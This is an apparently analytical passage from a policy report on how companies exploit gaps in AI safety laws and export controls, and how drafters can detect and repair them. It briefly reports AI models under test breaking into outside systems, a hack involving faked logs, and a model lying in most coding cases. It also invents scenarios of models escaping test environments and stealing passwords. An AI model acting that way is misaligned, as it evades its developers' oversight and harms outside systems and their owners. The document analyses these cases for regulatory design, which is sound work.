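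The most careful trial of a legal text comes from German building law. In *Planspiel zur BauGB-Novelle 2023/2024*, Bunzel, Coulmas and colleagues (2024) had six towns, ranging from Hemsbach (about 12,000 people) to Leipzig (about 629,000), apply a draft amendment to real cases from their files as though it were already in force. Officials received the draft in confidence with questions on each clause, tried it on their own plans between January and March 2024, and agreed on their verdicts in workshops in April and May.

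Leipzig's officials found a loophole in a draft clause on pre-emption, a town's right to take the buyer's place in certain property sales. The existing right did not cover the sale of individually owned flats. The draft extended it to purchases that unite all the flats on a plot in one person's hands. The officials pointed out that if one owner already holds all ten flats on a plot and sells them together, the sale doesn't unite anything, so the clause would not apply. A married couple, or a parent company and its subsidiary, might also divide the flats between them. The officials asked the legislature to cover these cases, but warned that about 4,850 flats a year change hands in Leipzig and that checking even some of those sales would take staff time.

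The towns also found that a duty could be useless even if everyone obeyed it. One clause required certain plans to describe how climate change would affect the use of the land. Hanover concluded that officials could satisfy the clause with stock phrases, slightly adapted for each plan, and asked for it to be deleted. A safety law that tells companies to "describe" their approach to a risk could fail in the same way, and drafters could test this by asking a few companies to write the description.

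Hanover tested another clause, which would let towns take land for social housing when they redraw plot boundaries. Officials recalculated a real case with that land valued at zero euros per square metre, far below any realistic price, and the scheme still worked. Drafters could test a compute threshold or a penalty with equally extreme values.

That draft never became law because the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024. A new bill before the Bundestag, the German parliament, in June 2026 drops the wording that Leipzig criticised. It limits pre-emption of flats to certain run-down properties in towns that adopt a bylaw. For other property, it extends the right to contracts that together come close to a sale, and would have officials consider linked contracts as a whole, much as American courts do with linked steps in a tax scheme. It is unclear how much of this came from the first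 trial. According to vhw, a housing association that helped run the 2024 trial, six towns had been testing the new proposals since November 2025.

### How far to trust the results

A game can show that a sequence of moves is possible, but not how likely it is, even after many repetitions. The organisers choose the players, the budgets and the penalty, so if players delay a report in seven games out of ten, it doesn't follow that a real company has a 70 percent chance of doing the same. A single game is reason enough to re-examine a clause, but any change should be based on the clause's text and the costs, which others can check.

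Results also depend heavily on who plays. Most groups came to Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, and five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Such players may expect companies to neglect safety and play accordingly. The three facilitators had designed the game, ruled on the moves and helped write the study, and they had filled in records for only 17 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and also noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. Campaigners may likewise struggle to play a company's lawyer convincingly.

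The German trial had a different bias, because only municipal officials took part. They foresaw no difficulty with a clause on "share deals", in which an investor buys a company that owns a building instead of buying the building. The clause covered an owner who puts land into a company, but did not clearly cover a later sale of the company's shares. An investor's lawyer would probably have tried such a sale first. Bunzel and colleagues describe the results as authentic but not representative.

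Few games can be checked against later events, and those comparisons are difficult. In 1990 a regional health authority in England simulated a planned reform that would make hospitals compete for contracts from health authorities and family doctors. In this exercise, called the Rubber Windmill, the simulated market collapsed. The government introduced the reform in April 1991 without any meaningful pilot, according to *The NHS Internal Market* (MacKillop, Sheard and colleagues, 2018). The real market did not collapse, and MacKillop and colleagues describe mixed results, with some evidence of higher productivity but also higher management costs and possibly worse care.

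In a 1994 game, managers, doctors and patients spent two days playing out the next two years of a health service reform. As family doctors with their own budgets took a growing share of the money, the public bodies that bought care for everyone else lost their influence over hospitals. The game tested how the reform worked in practice rather than its legal wording, and it revealed an effect that no single participant had intended. *Changes 'could force patients to go private'* (Timmins, 1994) reports that the health authority repeated the exercise every year to prevent the problems it found, and that each run affected the health service's agenda. If a predicted problem did not occur, the game may have been wrong, or its warning may have made managers more cautious.

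One inexpensive check is to show the results to people who did not play. After a similar two-day simulation for *Windmill 2007*, the King's Fund, a health think tank, discussed the emerging findings with more than 100 people who worked in English health care. For a game on an AI rule, former compliance staff could say which moves their former employers would have rejected and why.

### Simulated players

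Language models can play the roles at little cost, so a drafting office could repeat a game hundreds of times and vary one feature, such as the number of investigators. LegalSim's simulated lawsuits showed that such players can at least suggest sequences of moves for people to examine.

Researchers have also begun to use simulations to compare policies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) combine a language model's estimates of how well each policy would reduce harm with experts' ratings of its cost and ordinary people's preferences to produce a shortlist of policies for further study. This could help a legislature choose between, say, audits and labels, but it doesn't address how a company would get around the audit clause.

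A model can serve as umpire too. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies the umpiring methods of traditional war games to AI judges. All the players' submissions came from fixed scripts, and no people took part, so the experiment can't show how an AI umpire would handle a lawyer who argues back. The study discloses that its author founded a consultancy that could profit from wider use of these methods.

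In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) doubt that anyone can properly validate such simulations. Researchers can't observe what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted, and simulated people may behave like stereotypes. Luo and colleagues also warn that an imperfect result can gain authority once it enters the official record, and that a good simulation would also help people with harmful aims. They want someone other than the commissioning body to validate each simulation. Much of their argument concerns marginalised groups, who have less power to object than AI companies do, but the validation problem is the same for both.

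AI models playing the roles in a war game may be least realistic in the situations where the game is most useful. A model playing the regulator can read 41 reports without getting tired, so the organisers have to write the staff limit into the rules. A model playing an executive may refuse to delay a report, or may delay it because of a hint in the prompt. Until someone compares simulated and human players on the same draft, an office should use simulated games only to generate moves, and have a lawyer check each move against the text.

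### Cost and yield

The one-day game described above takes about 31 person-days: 12 for the day itself, 6 for reading, 10 for preparation and 3 for writing up. A desk review of the same few clauses might take five specialists two days each, or 10 person-days. Both are rough estimates. A trial with real cases takes far more time. The German trial lasted almost ten months from the first workshop to the final report, and the smaller towns had few staff to spare for it.

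Nobody appears to have compared how many loopholes a desk review and a war game find in the same draft. The German reform offers an imperfect comparison. A careful reader could have found Leipzig's objection to "unite" without a trial, though the officials' knowledge of real sales probably helped. BNotK, the federal chamber of German notaries, noticed in its written comments on the 2026 draft that the share-deal rule did not settle whether a town would acquire the land or the company's shares. The six towns had not raised this question about the 2024 clause. The two drafts differed, but notaries handle these transactions for a living, and a few hours of their time may be more useful than another workshop with officials.

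A drafting office with little money should therefore start with a desk review that includes someone who arranges such deals professionally. If the reviewers disagree about how a rival or the regulator would react to a clause, the office can then spend an hour or two on a decision game for that clause. The full day is worth paying for if they still disagree and the clause would be hard to amend later.

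## Judging whether a rule has been gamed

Reviewers use desk reviews and war games to predict what companies could do under a rule. Once the rule takes effect, they can look at what companies have done, but the companies' motives may still be unclear. For example, a company may release a small model to stay below a compute threshold or because small models are cheap to run.

### Four conditions and five verdicts

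To show that a company gamed a rule, a reviewer needs evidence that:

1. the rule changed the company's behaviour
2. the new behaviour kept to the letter of the rule
3. it defeated the rule's purpose
4. the company had no innocent reason that would have been sufficient by itself

The second and third conditions come from Yew and colleagues, whose only other requirement is that the conduct makes economic sense. That requirement works for predictions but is too weak for judging past conduct, because most of what companies do makes economic sense. The first and fourth conditions replace it. They overlap, but a reviewer needs both. For example, if a laboratory starts to train smaller models in the month a law takes effect, the timing suggests that the law changed its behaviour. But if the price of chips doubled in the same month, the laboratory also had a sufficient innocent reason for the change.

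This standard is hard to meet. A reviewer who is 80 percent sure of each of the four conditions, and treats them as independent, should be only 41 percent sure that all of them hold. Drafters who want to close a gap in a rule can act on much weaker evidence, because they don't have to accuse anyone.

The evidence can lead to five verdicts:

- Plain breach: the conduct broke the words of the rule.
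- Disputed reading: informed people disagree about whether it did, and no court has settled the question.
- Ordinary compliance: the conduct kept to the words and did not defeat the purpose.
- Gap nobody exploited: the words allow a result that defeats the purpose, but nobody has shown that a company set out to use them.
- Proven avoidance: all four conditions hold, so the conduct is avoision and someone has the evidence to show it.

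The verdict on whether a rule has been gamed can change. Japan's Antarctic whale hunt rested on a disputed reading of the whaling rules until the International Court of Justice ruled against it in 2014, after which it was a plain breach.

### Design records: chips made for China

A product's design sometimes shows why a company made it. The clearest example in AI involves an American export control rather than a safety law.

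In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, since it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992.

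The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could escape it by lowering either figure. It kept the A100's processing performance, cut the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the more powerful H100, selling the Chinese version as the H800. Euronews (2022) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second phrase closely matches the rule, which also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach the limit. Advertising for one Chinese server that offered the A800 had previously featured the A100.

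The dates need checking because Nvidia put the A800 into production in the third quarter of 2022, before the rule came out in October. But the government had already told Nvidia in August that the A100, the H100 and future chips above similar limits would need licences. According to Fortune (2023), the controls put hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's revenue at risk.

The A800 meets all four conditions. Nvidia created it in response to the controls, and it stayed within their wording. No customer would choose a slower connection for its own sake, so an innocent reason is hard to find. The government wanted the controls to limit China's ability to train advanced AI with military uses, but a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training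 capability". DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had also designed to comply with the original controls.

Nvidia's best defence is that setting a numerical limit implicitly allows companies to sell whatever falls below it, and that the government had also said it did not want to interfere unduly with trade. That is a good reason not to punish Nvidia, but the verdict is still proven avoidance, which does not imply that Nvidia broke the law.

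The 2023 revision dropped the transfer rate. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its processing performance reached 4,800, which covered the A800 and the H800. The Bureau also limited performance density, which is performance divided by chip area, so that customers could not simply buy more small chips. A middle tier covered data-centre chips with performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6, or performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the government before sending these to China.

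Nvidia then prepared three more chips for the Chinese market:

| Chip | Processing performance | Performance density | Limit it stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Performance of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Performance of 1,600 |

Each chip is within 4 percent of a different limit. The H20 also exchanges data at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100, so Nvidia restored the speed it had cut as soon as the rule stopped limiting it. This pattern would be hard to explain without the rule.

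It is less clear that the H20 defeated the rule's purpose. It has only 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, although its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. The US government has been inconsistent. It imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and agreed a few months later to allow sales again. In January 2026 it moved the much more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H20 is therefore closer to ordinary compliance than the A800, even though there is stronger evidence that Nvidia designed the H20 around the rule.

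Chinese companies could also use the restricted chips in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. An unlicensed sale to a subsidiary in Singapore would clearly breach this rule. Renting time on a Singaporean company's chips was harder to judge. By October 2023, the Bureau had noticed that Chinese companies were using foreign data centres, but it asked cloud providers for comments instead of banning the practice.

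It took another three years to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November 2026, against circumvention through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips among linked sites. They might still try several unconnected sites, each just below the limit.

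The Bureau also made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable", so that status is in dispute, at least until a court rules.

For an AI safety law, similar evidence might be a model version made for one jurisdiction, or a planning document that gives the legal threshold as the reason to stop training. Anyone can read a chip's transfer rate in a brochure, but companies usually keep their training compute secret, so an investigator would probably need a whistleblower or a subpoena.

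### Field audits: New York City's hiring law

People without access to a company's records can still check whether it takes the public steps a law requires. New York City's Local Law 144 suits this method well. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, post the results online and notify applicants.

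For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

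The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, so we can't conclude that about 95 percent of employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent and the interview and references 30 percent each needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30 percent and raises the interview's to 40, it no longer needs one.

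Nobody outside a company can see those weights. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a document's absence is lawful. They list seven possible explanations, including that the employer uses no such tool, has never heard of the law, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or sends the notice by email. Fourteen audits among the 267 employers would mean 88 percent compliance if only 16 of them used a covered tool, but 10 percent if 134 did.

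The study also found signs of several kinds of conduct. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City, which is ordinary compliance. In a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, which would be a plain breach.

Such employers would have had a motive. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's, lawyers often treat the gap as a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80 percent, although auditors said many tools on the market do worse. An employer with bad results might rather pay the maximum fine, $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, than publish evidence that applicants could use in a much larger lawsuit. Wright and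 colleagues point out that their data fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

The state comptroller later audited the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency, so the low number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying.

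The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But all 32 companies in the review had already published audits, so it revealed nothing about employers that had not. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the hiring tools. It declined to look for possible violations that no one had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints.

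Demonstrations could show how much weight an employer gives a score. To prove avoidance, the agency would also need the earlier settings. It would have good reason to suspect an employer that changed the weight from 40 to 30 percent in the month the law took effect but kept using the score as before.

### Statistics: clustering below a threshold

Economists can detect some avoidance without examining individual companies. If a rule applies only above a threshold and people adjust to escape it, more of them than expected end up just below the threshold and fewer just above it. Economists call this bunching.

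Suppose a tax applies to shops with annual sales of 100,000 euros or more. An economist sorts the shops by sales into bands 5,000 euros wide and fits a smooth curve to the number of shops in each band far from the threshold. The curve gives an estimate of how many shops the bands near the threshold would contain without the tax.

| Annual sales (euros) | Expected shops | Actual shops | Difference |
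|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 to 95,000 | 480 | 500 | +20 |
| 95,000 to 100,000 | 460 | 640 | +180 |
| 100,000 to 105,000 | 440 | 290 | −150 |
| 105,000 to 110,000 | 420 | 370 | −50 |

There are 200 more shops than expected below the threshold and 200 fewer above it, so about 200 shops have probably moved from above to below. But some shops might report sales just under 100,000 euros because people like round numbers. The economist can test this when the threshold changes. If the threshold rises to 120,000 euros and the cluster moves with it, the tax is the cause.

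This is good evidence that the rule changed behaviour in the group as a whole, but it doesn't identify which shops responded. Of the 640 shops in the band just below the threshold, 460 would have been there without the rule, so an inspector who accused one at random would be wrong 72 percent of the time. The table also doesn't show how the other 180 got there. One may have closed for December, another may have split into two companies, and a third may have hidden cash, which is evasion.

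The same method could in principle reveal whether developers stop training just below 10^26 operations, but there are too few models at present. Suppose 30 models used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If an economist divides that range into 20 equal bands, each contains 1.5 models on average. Four models in the band just below 10^26 might look suspicious, but chance alone would put four or more there about 7 percent of the time. With 300 models, the same proportion would mean 40 models in that band instead of the expected 15, which would almost never happen by chance.

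Secrecy makes it even harder to tell whether models cluster just below the threshold, in the band from about 7.9 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations. If outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations might appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, which would blur any cluster. There is also little data from before the laws. Anthropic did not disclose a figure for each of its 2026 models, but it said that many used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. This is some evidence against clustering, since a company that only wanted to escape the threshold would have stopped just below it.

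A regulator could collect confidential compute figures for all models above, say, 10^24 operations, including those too small to trigger any duties. After several years, it might have enough data for a useful test.

### Verdicts on the AI safety cases

The table applies the five verdicts to the AI safety laws and company frameworks. For a framework, a plain breach means the company broke a promise, which may also be unlawful.

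| Case | Verdict | Reason | Strongest contrary view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain misalignment safeguards | Disputed reading | OpenAI reads the rule as requiring them only for models with long-range autonomy | The safeguards column contains no such condition, so this was a breach |
| OpenAI did not say whether the models in the July 2026 hack were "Critical" | Disputed reading | Words such as "novel" and "hardened" are vague | The models planned and carried out a real attack, which fits the definition |
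| OpenAI's system cards assign no risk tiers | Disputed reading | OpenAI never expressly promised to publish them | SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments, and critics found none for loss of control |
| OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate frameworks for SB 53 | Gap nobody exploited | The law sets no minimum content, and a separate document can have honest uses | A thinner binding document leaves the state less to enforce |
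| California received no report it considered due on the Hugging Face hack | Gap nobody exploited | The hack injured nobody, and OpenAI did not plan it to escape the law | The faked logs met the deception limb, so OpenAI owed a report |
| Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems | Disputed reading | Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act covers testing | Duties apply throughout a model's life, and the Commission says OpenAI owed a report on one incident |
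| Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations | Gap nobody exploited | Efficiency saves money, and Anthropic asked for a lower threshold | Outsiders cannot check whether the law influenced the size of any model |
| Anthropic dropped its pause commitment | Ordinary compliance | It changed its own policy openly | It also replaced a threshold that it was finding hard to rule out |
| Anthropic widened the exception to its pause in 2024 | Gap nobody exploited | No evidence shows that it ever used the exception | The company could keep advertising a pause it might never carry out |
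| Google relied on existing risk evaluations for an upgraded Deep Think | Disputed reading | Its framework has no number for a "material" increase | A gain of more than 50 points is material by any ordinary standard |
| xAI released a coding model that exceeded its limit on lying | Disputed reading | xAI says the limit does not cover coding models | The model lied 71.9 percent of the time, so xAI broke its promise |
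| xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent against a limit of 50 | Ordinary compliance | It met the limit, and nobody has shown that xAI tuned it to pass | A score so close to the limit suggests training for the test |
| Anthropic ran evaluations three days late, and xAI published its full framework six months late | Plain breach | Each company missed its own deadline | The promises were voluntary, and Anthropic disclosed its delay |
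| Meta restricted its Llama licences | Ordinary compliance | Calling a model open is not a legal claim to the exemption, and a company may stay out of the EU | Llama 4's terms still let Europeans use products built on it |
| Nine descriptions on Hugging Face call the EU Act inapplicable | Ordinary compliance | Nothing suggests that anyone redesigned a product | Companies rarely publish their legal strategy |

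None of the 15 cases is proven avoidance. The separate frameworks for SB 53 come closest. The companies clearly wrote them because of the law, which does not forbid a thin framework. But it is uncertain whether these frameworks defeat the law's purpose, since both companies still publish their more detailed policies. OpenAI also had an innocent reason to write a separate framework, because SB 53 covers smaller disasters than its voluntary framework does. An internal memo recommending a thin document to limit liability would change the verdict. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might produce such documents, but so far it has produced only allegations.

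The laws have applied only briefly, if at all. SB 53 took effect 11 months ago. The EU's duties for new general-purpose models have applied for 16 months, and the Commission has been able to enforce them for only four. The New York and Illinois acts and the EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet.

Time can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia's A800 chip became public about a month after the export rule. Nvidia had far more to gain from a loophole than AI developers do under SB 53. It expected the controls to put about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report, and its penalties are small, so avoiding it may not be worth the trouble. Some companies may also have avoided these laws without anyone noticing, since outsiders can't see most of the relevant decisions. If California adopts the baseline standards and shutdown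 power that state officials have proposed, developers will have much more to gain from a loophole.

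## Choosing a repair and testing it

Drafters can close a gap without proving that anyone exploited it. They have seven main options, which differ in their drawbacks and in the gaps they leave open.

### Seven ways to respond

Tightening the definition is usually the easiest repair, and companies can see exactly what changed. The Illinois act may already have closed the gap that lets two companies split a training run. California's SB 53 doesn't define "person", but the engrossed Illinois bill defines it to include any "group of persons acting in concert". Under that wording, two companies that planned a split together would probably count as one developer. But a tighter definition covers only the routes its drafter thought of. A company that decides on its own to stop training below the threshold, then sells the model to a stranger, is not acting in concert with the buyer.

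If a law has a second trigger, a company must avoid both to escape its duties. Casper and colleagues want compute and cost each to trigger duties independently, partly because an error or fraud in one figure may not affect the other. However, a second trigger also brings more harmless models under the law. It fails as a repair if both measures fall together, as they do when better algorithms let companies train models with less compute and money. A capability test would be more independent of these measures, but harder to apply.

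A purpose-based backstop, such as a general anti-avoidance rule, can cover schemes nobody foresaw, but it makes the law less certain. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a weak version, which requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". That could help the state on an ambiguous point, such as whether a nerve-agent attack with 40 victims is a reportable incident, but it can't remove an injury condition that the legislature wrote in plain words.

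If the problem is that a company judges itself, drafters can give the decision to an outside assessor. This costs money and exposes trade secrets to more people, and the assessor may not be very independent. In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. The engrossed bill also lets the developer restrict the auditor's note-taking for security reasons, and it entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the report.

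California has chosen voluntary outside assessments, so a company that expects a bad result can avoid one by not asking for it. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, sets standards of expertise and independence for the assessors, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

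Requiring a company to disclose its reasoning is cheaper and leaves the decision with the company. For example, a rule could require a developer to file a one-page explanation when it decides an incident is not reportable. An investigator could later compare the explanation with what the company knew. This requirement achieves little if nobody reads the explanations or if companies fill them with stock phrases.

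An agency with the power to change a threshold doesn't have to wait for the legislature. But elected representatives lose some control, and companies find it harder to plan. Lobbyists will also turn to the agency, which can weaken the threshold as easily as strengthen it.

Finally, drafters can accept the gap. This makes sense if the gap does little harm or if every repair would cover too many harmless cases. That decision can become wrong as circumstances change, so reviewers should record in their log what would make them reconsider it. For SB 53's lighter treatment of small companies, that could be the release of a dangerous model by a company with less than $500 million in revenue.

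### A reporting duty, repaired and tested

Suppose a law contains this invented clause, modelled on SB 53's provision on loss of control:

> A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise such conditions because incident reports are supposed to tell the government something new, and it will usually hear about deaths anyway. They also object to conditions that a developer can judge only after an investigation, such as whether a model was deceptive, because the report should come first. They think loss of control and deception should each be enough to require a report, but neither should be necessary.

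A drafter writes two replacements:

> Draft A: A developer must report any event in which a frontier model acts against its developer's instructions.

> Draft B: A developer must report any event in which a frontier model (a) gains access to a computer system that the developer did not assign to it, or (b) causes death or bodily injury through a loss of control.

Before comparing them, the drafter invents five events. In each one, the model disobeys an instruction:

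- Serious intrusion: a model breaks out of a test environment and copies patient records from a hospital's server.
- Near miss: a model steals a working password to a power company's controls, but an engineer shuts it down before it logs in.
- Routine test failure: a model tries to leave a sealed test environment and fails.
- Trivial bug: a coding agent working on an employee's laptop renames some files it should have left alone, and the employee restores them in a minute.
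- Real injury: a model running a laboratory robot ignores a stop command, and the robot's arm breaks a technician's wrist.

| Event | Should the state know? | Original clause | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious intrusion | Yes | Missed | Reported | Reported |
| Near miss | Yes | Missed | Reported | Missed |
| Routine test failure | No | Not reported | False alarm | Not reported |
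| Trivial bug | No | Not reported | False alarm | Not reported |
| Real injury | Yes | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Total | | 2 misses | 2 false alarms | 1 miss |

The five events are not equally common, which weakens the case for Draft A even if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose that in one year a developer has 2 intrusions, 6 near misses, 3,000 routine test failures and 10,000 trivial bugs, and nobody gets hurt. Draft A would produce 13,008 reports, of which 8 matter. The regulator in the war game can review 48 reports a year. If it chose them at random, it would have about a 3 percent chance of opening even one of the 8. Draft B would produce reports only for the 2 intrusions and miss the 6 near misses.

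The drafter therefore keeps Draft B and extends (a) to a model that "obtains a working means of access" to such a system. The clause now gives the right result for all five events, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the drafter wrote it with those events in mind.

A colleague who has not seen the text should invent more. One suggestion is an agent that opens a public web page while doing research. Nobody assigned that website's server to the agent, so the clause would require huge numbers of pointless reports. Another is an agent that has permission to use a customer's database and deletes it. The clause misses this event because the agent already had access. The next version reads:

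> A developer must report any event in which a frontier model
> (a) gains access to a computer system, or obtains a working means of access to one, without the owner's permission or against the developer's restrictions;
> (b) deletes or alters another person's data without permission; or
> (c) causes death or bodily injury through a loss of control.

This version classifies both new events correctly. But when the drafter retests the original five, the new wording wrongly covers the trivial bug, because the employee's files are "another person's data". Limiting (b) to "data belonging to someone outside the company" fixes that. A bug that renamed a customer's files would still count, so the drafter may want to require a minimum amount of damage.

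To make reporting less of a burden in doubtful cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send only a simple notice at first if a prompt full report would get in the way of handling an event. The full report would follow once the event is over or an official asks for one.

California's legislators could also borrow from SB 53, which defines "critical safety incident" twice. For stolen weights, the definition in the whistleblower chapter accepts property damage or loss in place of an injury. Copying that wording into the other definition would be an easy amendment, but it would not have covered the Hugging Face hack, because both definitions require an injury when a developer loses control of a model.

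### Objections to closing loopholes

The redraft supports the common objection that closing loopholes makes a law longer and creates new loopholes. After the last fix, the clause is more than three times its original length, and one repair caused a new false alarm. Rerunning old cases after every change finds some of these problems before adoption. Some repairs, however, shorten a text. Deleting "that causes death or bodily injury" would have cut the original clause by a third, although lawyers would then argue more about what "loss of control" means. Drafters should stop when the remaining misses would do less harm than the complexity of another fix.

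Broad wording can also burden small companies. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while giving the state the data it needs on new risks. The claim about data became harder to defend after July 2026, when the state said it was not owed a report on the Hugging Face hack. But drafters can broaden what companies must report without changing which companies must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, fewer than the five the San Francisco Public Press had counted. At the current compute threshold, a broader incident definition would therefore burden few companies.

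Selective enforcement is a more serious worry, because under Draft A almost every developer would fail to report something, and an attorney general could sue whichever company was unpopular. Wording that describes observable events, such as access without the owner's permission, reduces this risk because companies can comply with it, but an official still chooses which violations to pursue. Regulators could publish their reasons when they decline to act, so that outsiders can compare cases.

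Other loopholes are deliberate political compromises. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late concessions in SB 53, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes several stricter provisions of SB 1047, such as mandatory audits, as "politically rejected". A reviewer who quietly reworded such a clause would overturn a political decision. The reviewer should flag the gap, describe a serious event that the law does not cover as a result, estimate the cost of closing the gap and leave the choice to legislators.

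Earlier versions of a bill can help show whether a loophole was a deliberate compromise or a drafting mistake. The requirement that a theft of model weights cause injury was probably deliberate, because legislators added it late, along with other concessions to opponents. The mismatch between the act's two definitions looks more like a mistake, because no obvious compromise explains it.

### Whether to publish a loophole

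A public list of loopholes helps drafters elsewhere who are copying the same text, and it puts pressure on a reluctant legislature to act. But it also shows companies loopholes they would otherwise have to find themselves.

Security researchers face the same choice with software flaws, and many use coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it once the maker has fixed it or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The delay protects users while the maker prepares a fix, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report.

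Keeping a loophole secret is less useful for laws than for software. A software company can often issue a fix within days, but a legislature may need a year and has to debate the amendment in public, so the loophole becomes known before it is fixed. The companies most likely to use the loophole also have lawyers who may have found it already. Nobody can exploit a rule that is still a draft, so a reviewer of a draft should usually publish their findings early enough for the drafters to respond.

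A private report to the drafter or regulator is better if the rule is already in force, the loophole is easy to use but not obvious, the harm would be hard to reverse, and an agency can close the loophole quickly. Suppose a reviewer finds an accounting trick that brings dangerous models below a threshold, and the regulator can ban it by changing its guidance. The reviewer could tell the regulator privately, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues did with their tax strategies, and plan to publish six months later. Telling more than one official is safer, because people in the office that receives the report may have wanted the loophole.

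### Reviews and powers to amend

Even a well-tested repair can stop working as technology changes. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period either can extend by another three months.

California's yearly reviews of its main definitions lead only to recommendations to the legislature. Amendments to the vetoed SB 1047, as described by the California State Assembly, would have gone further by letting a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027. SB 53 does let the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

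The other two states have broader arrangements. The Illinois bill requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from 2029 and recommend any updates to the whole act, which could include the incident definition. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's financial regulator can write rules under the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements. The regulator might therefore be able to require companies to report intrusions that injured nobody, although a company could argue that this goes beyond the act's definition of an incident.

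### Whistleblowers

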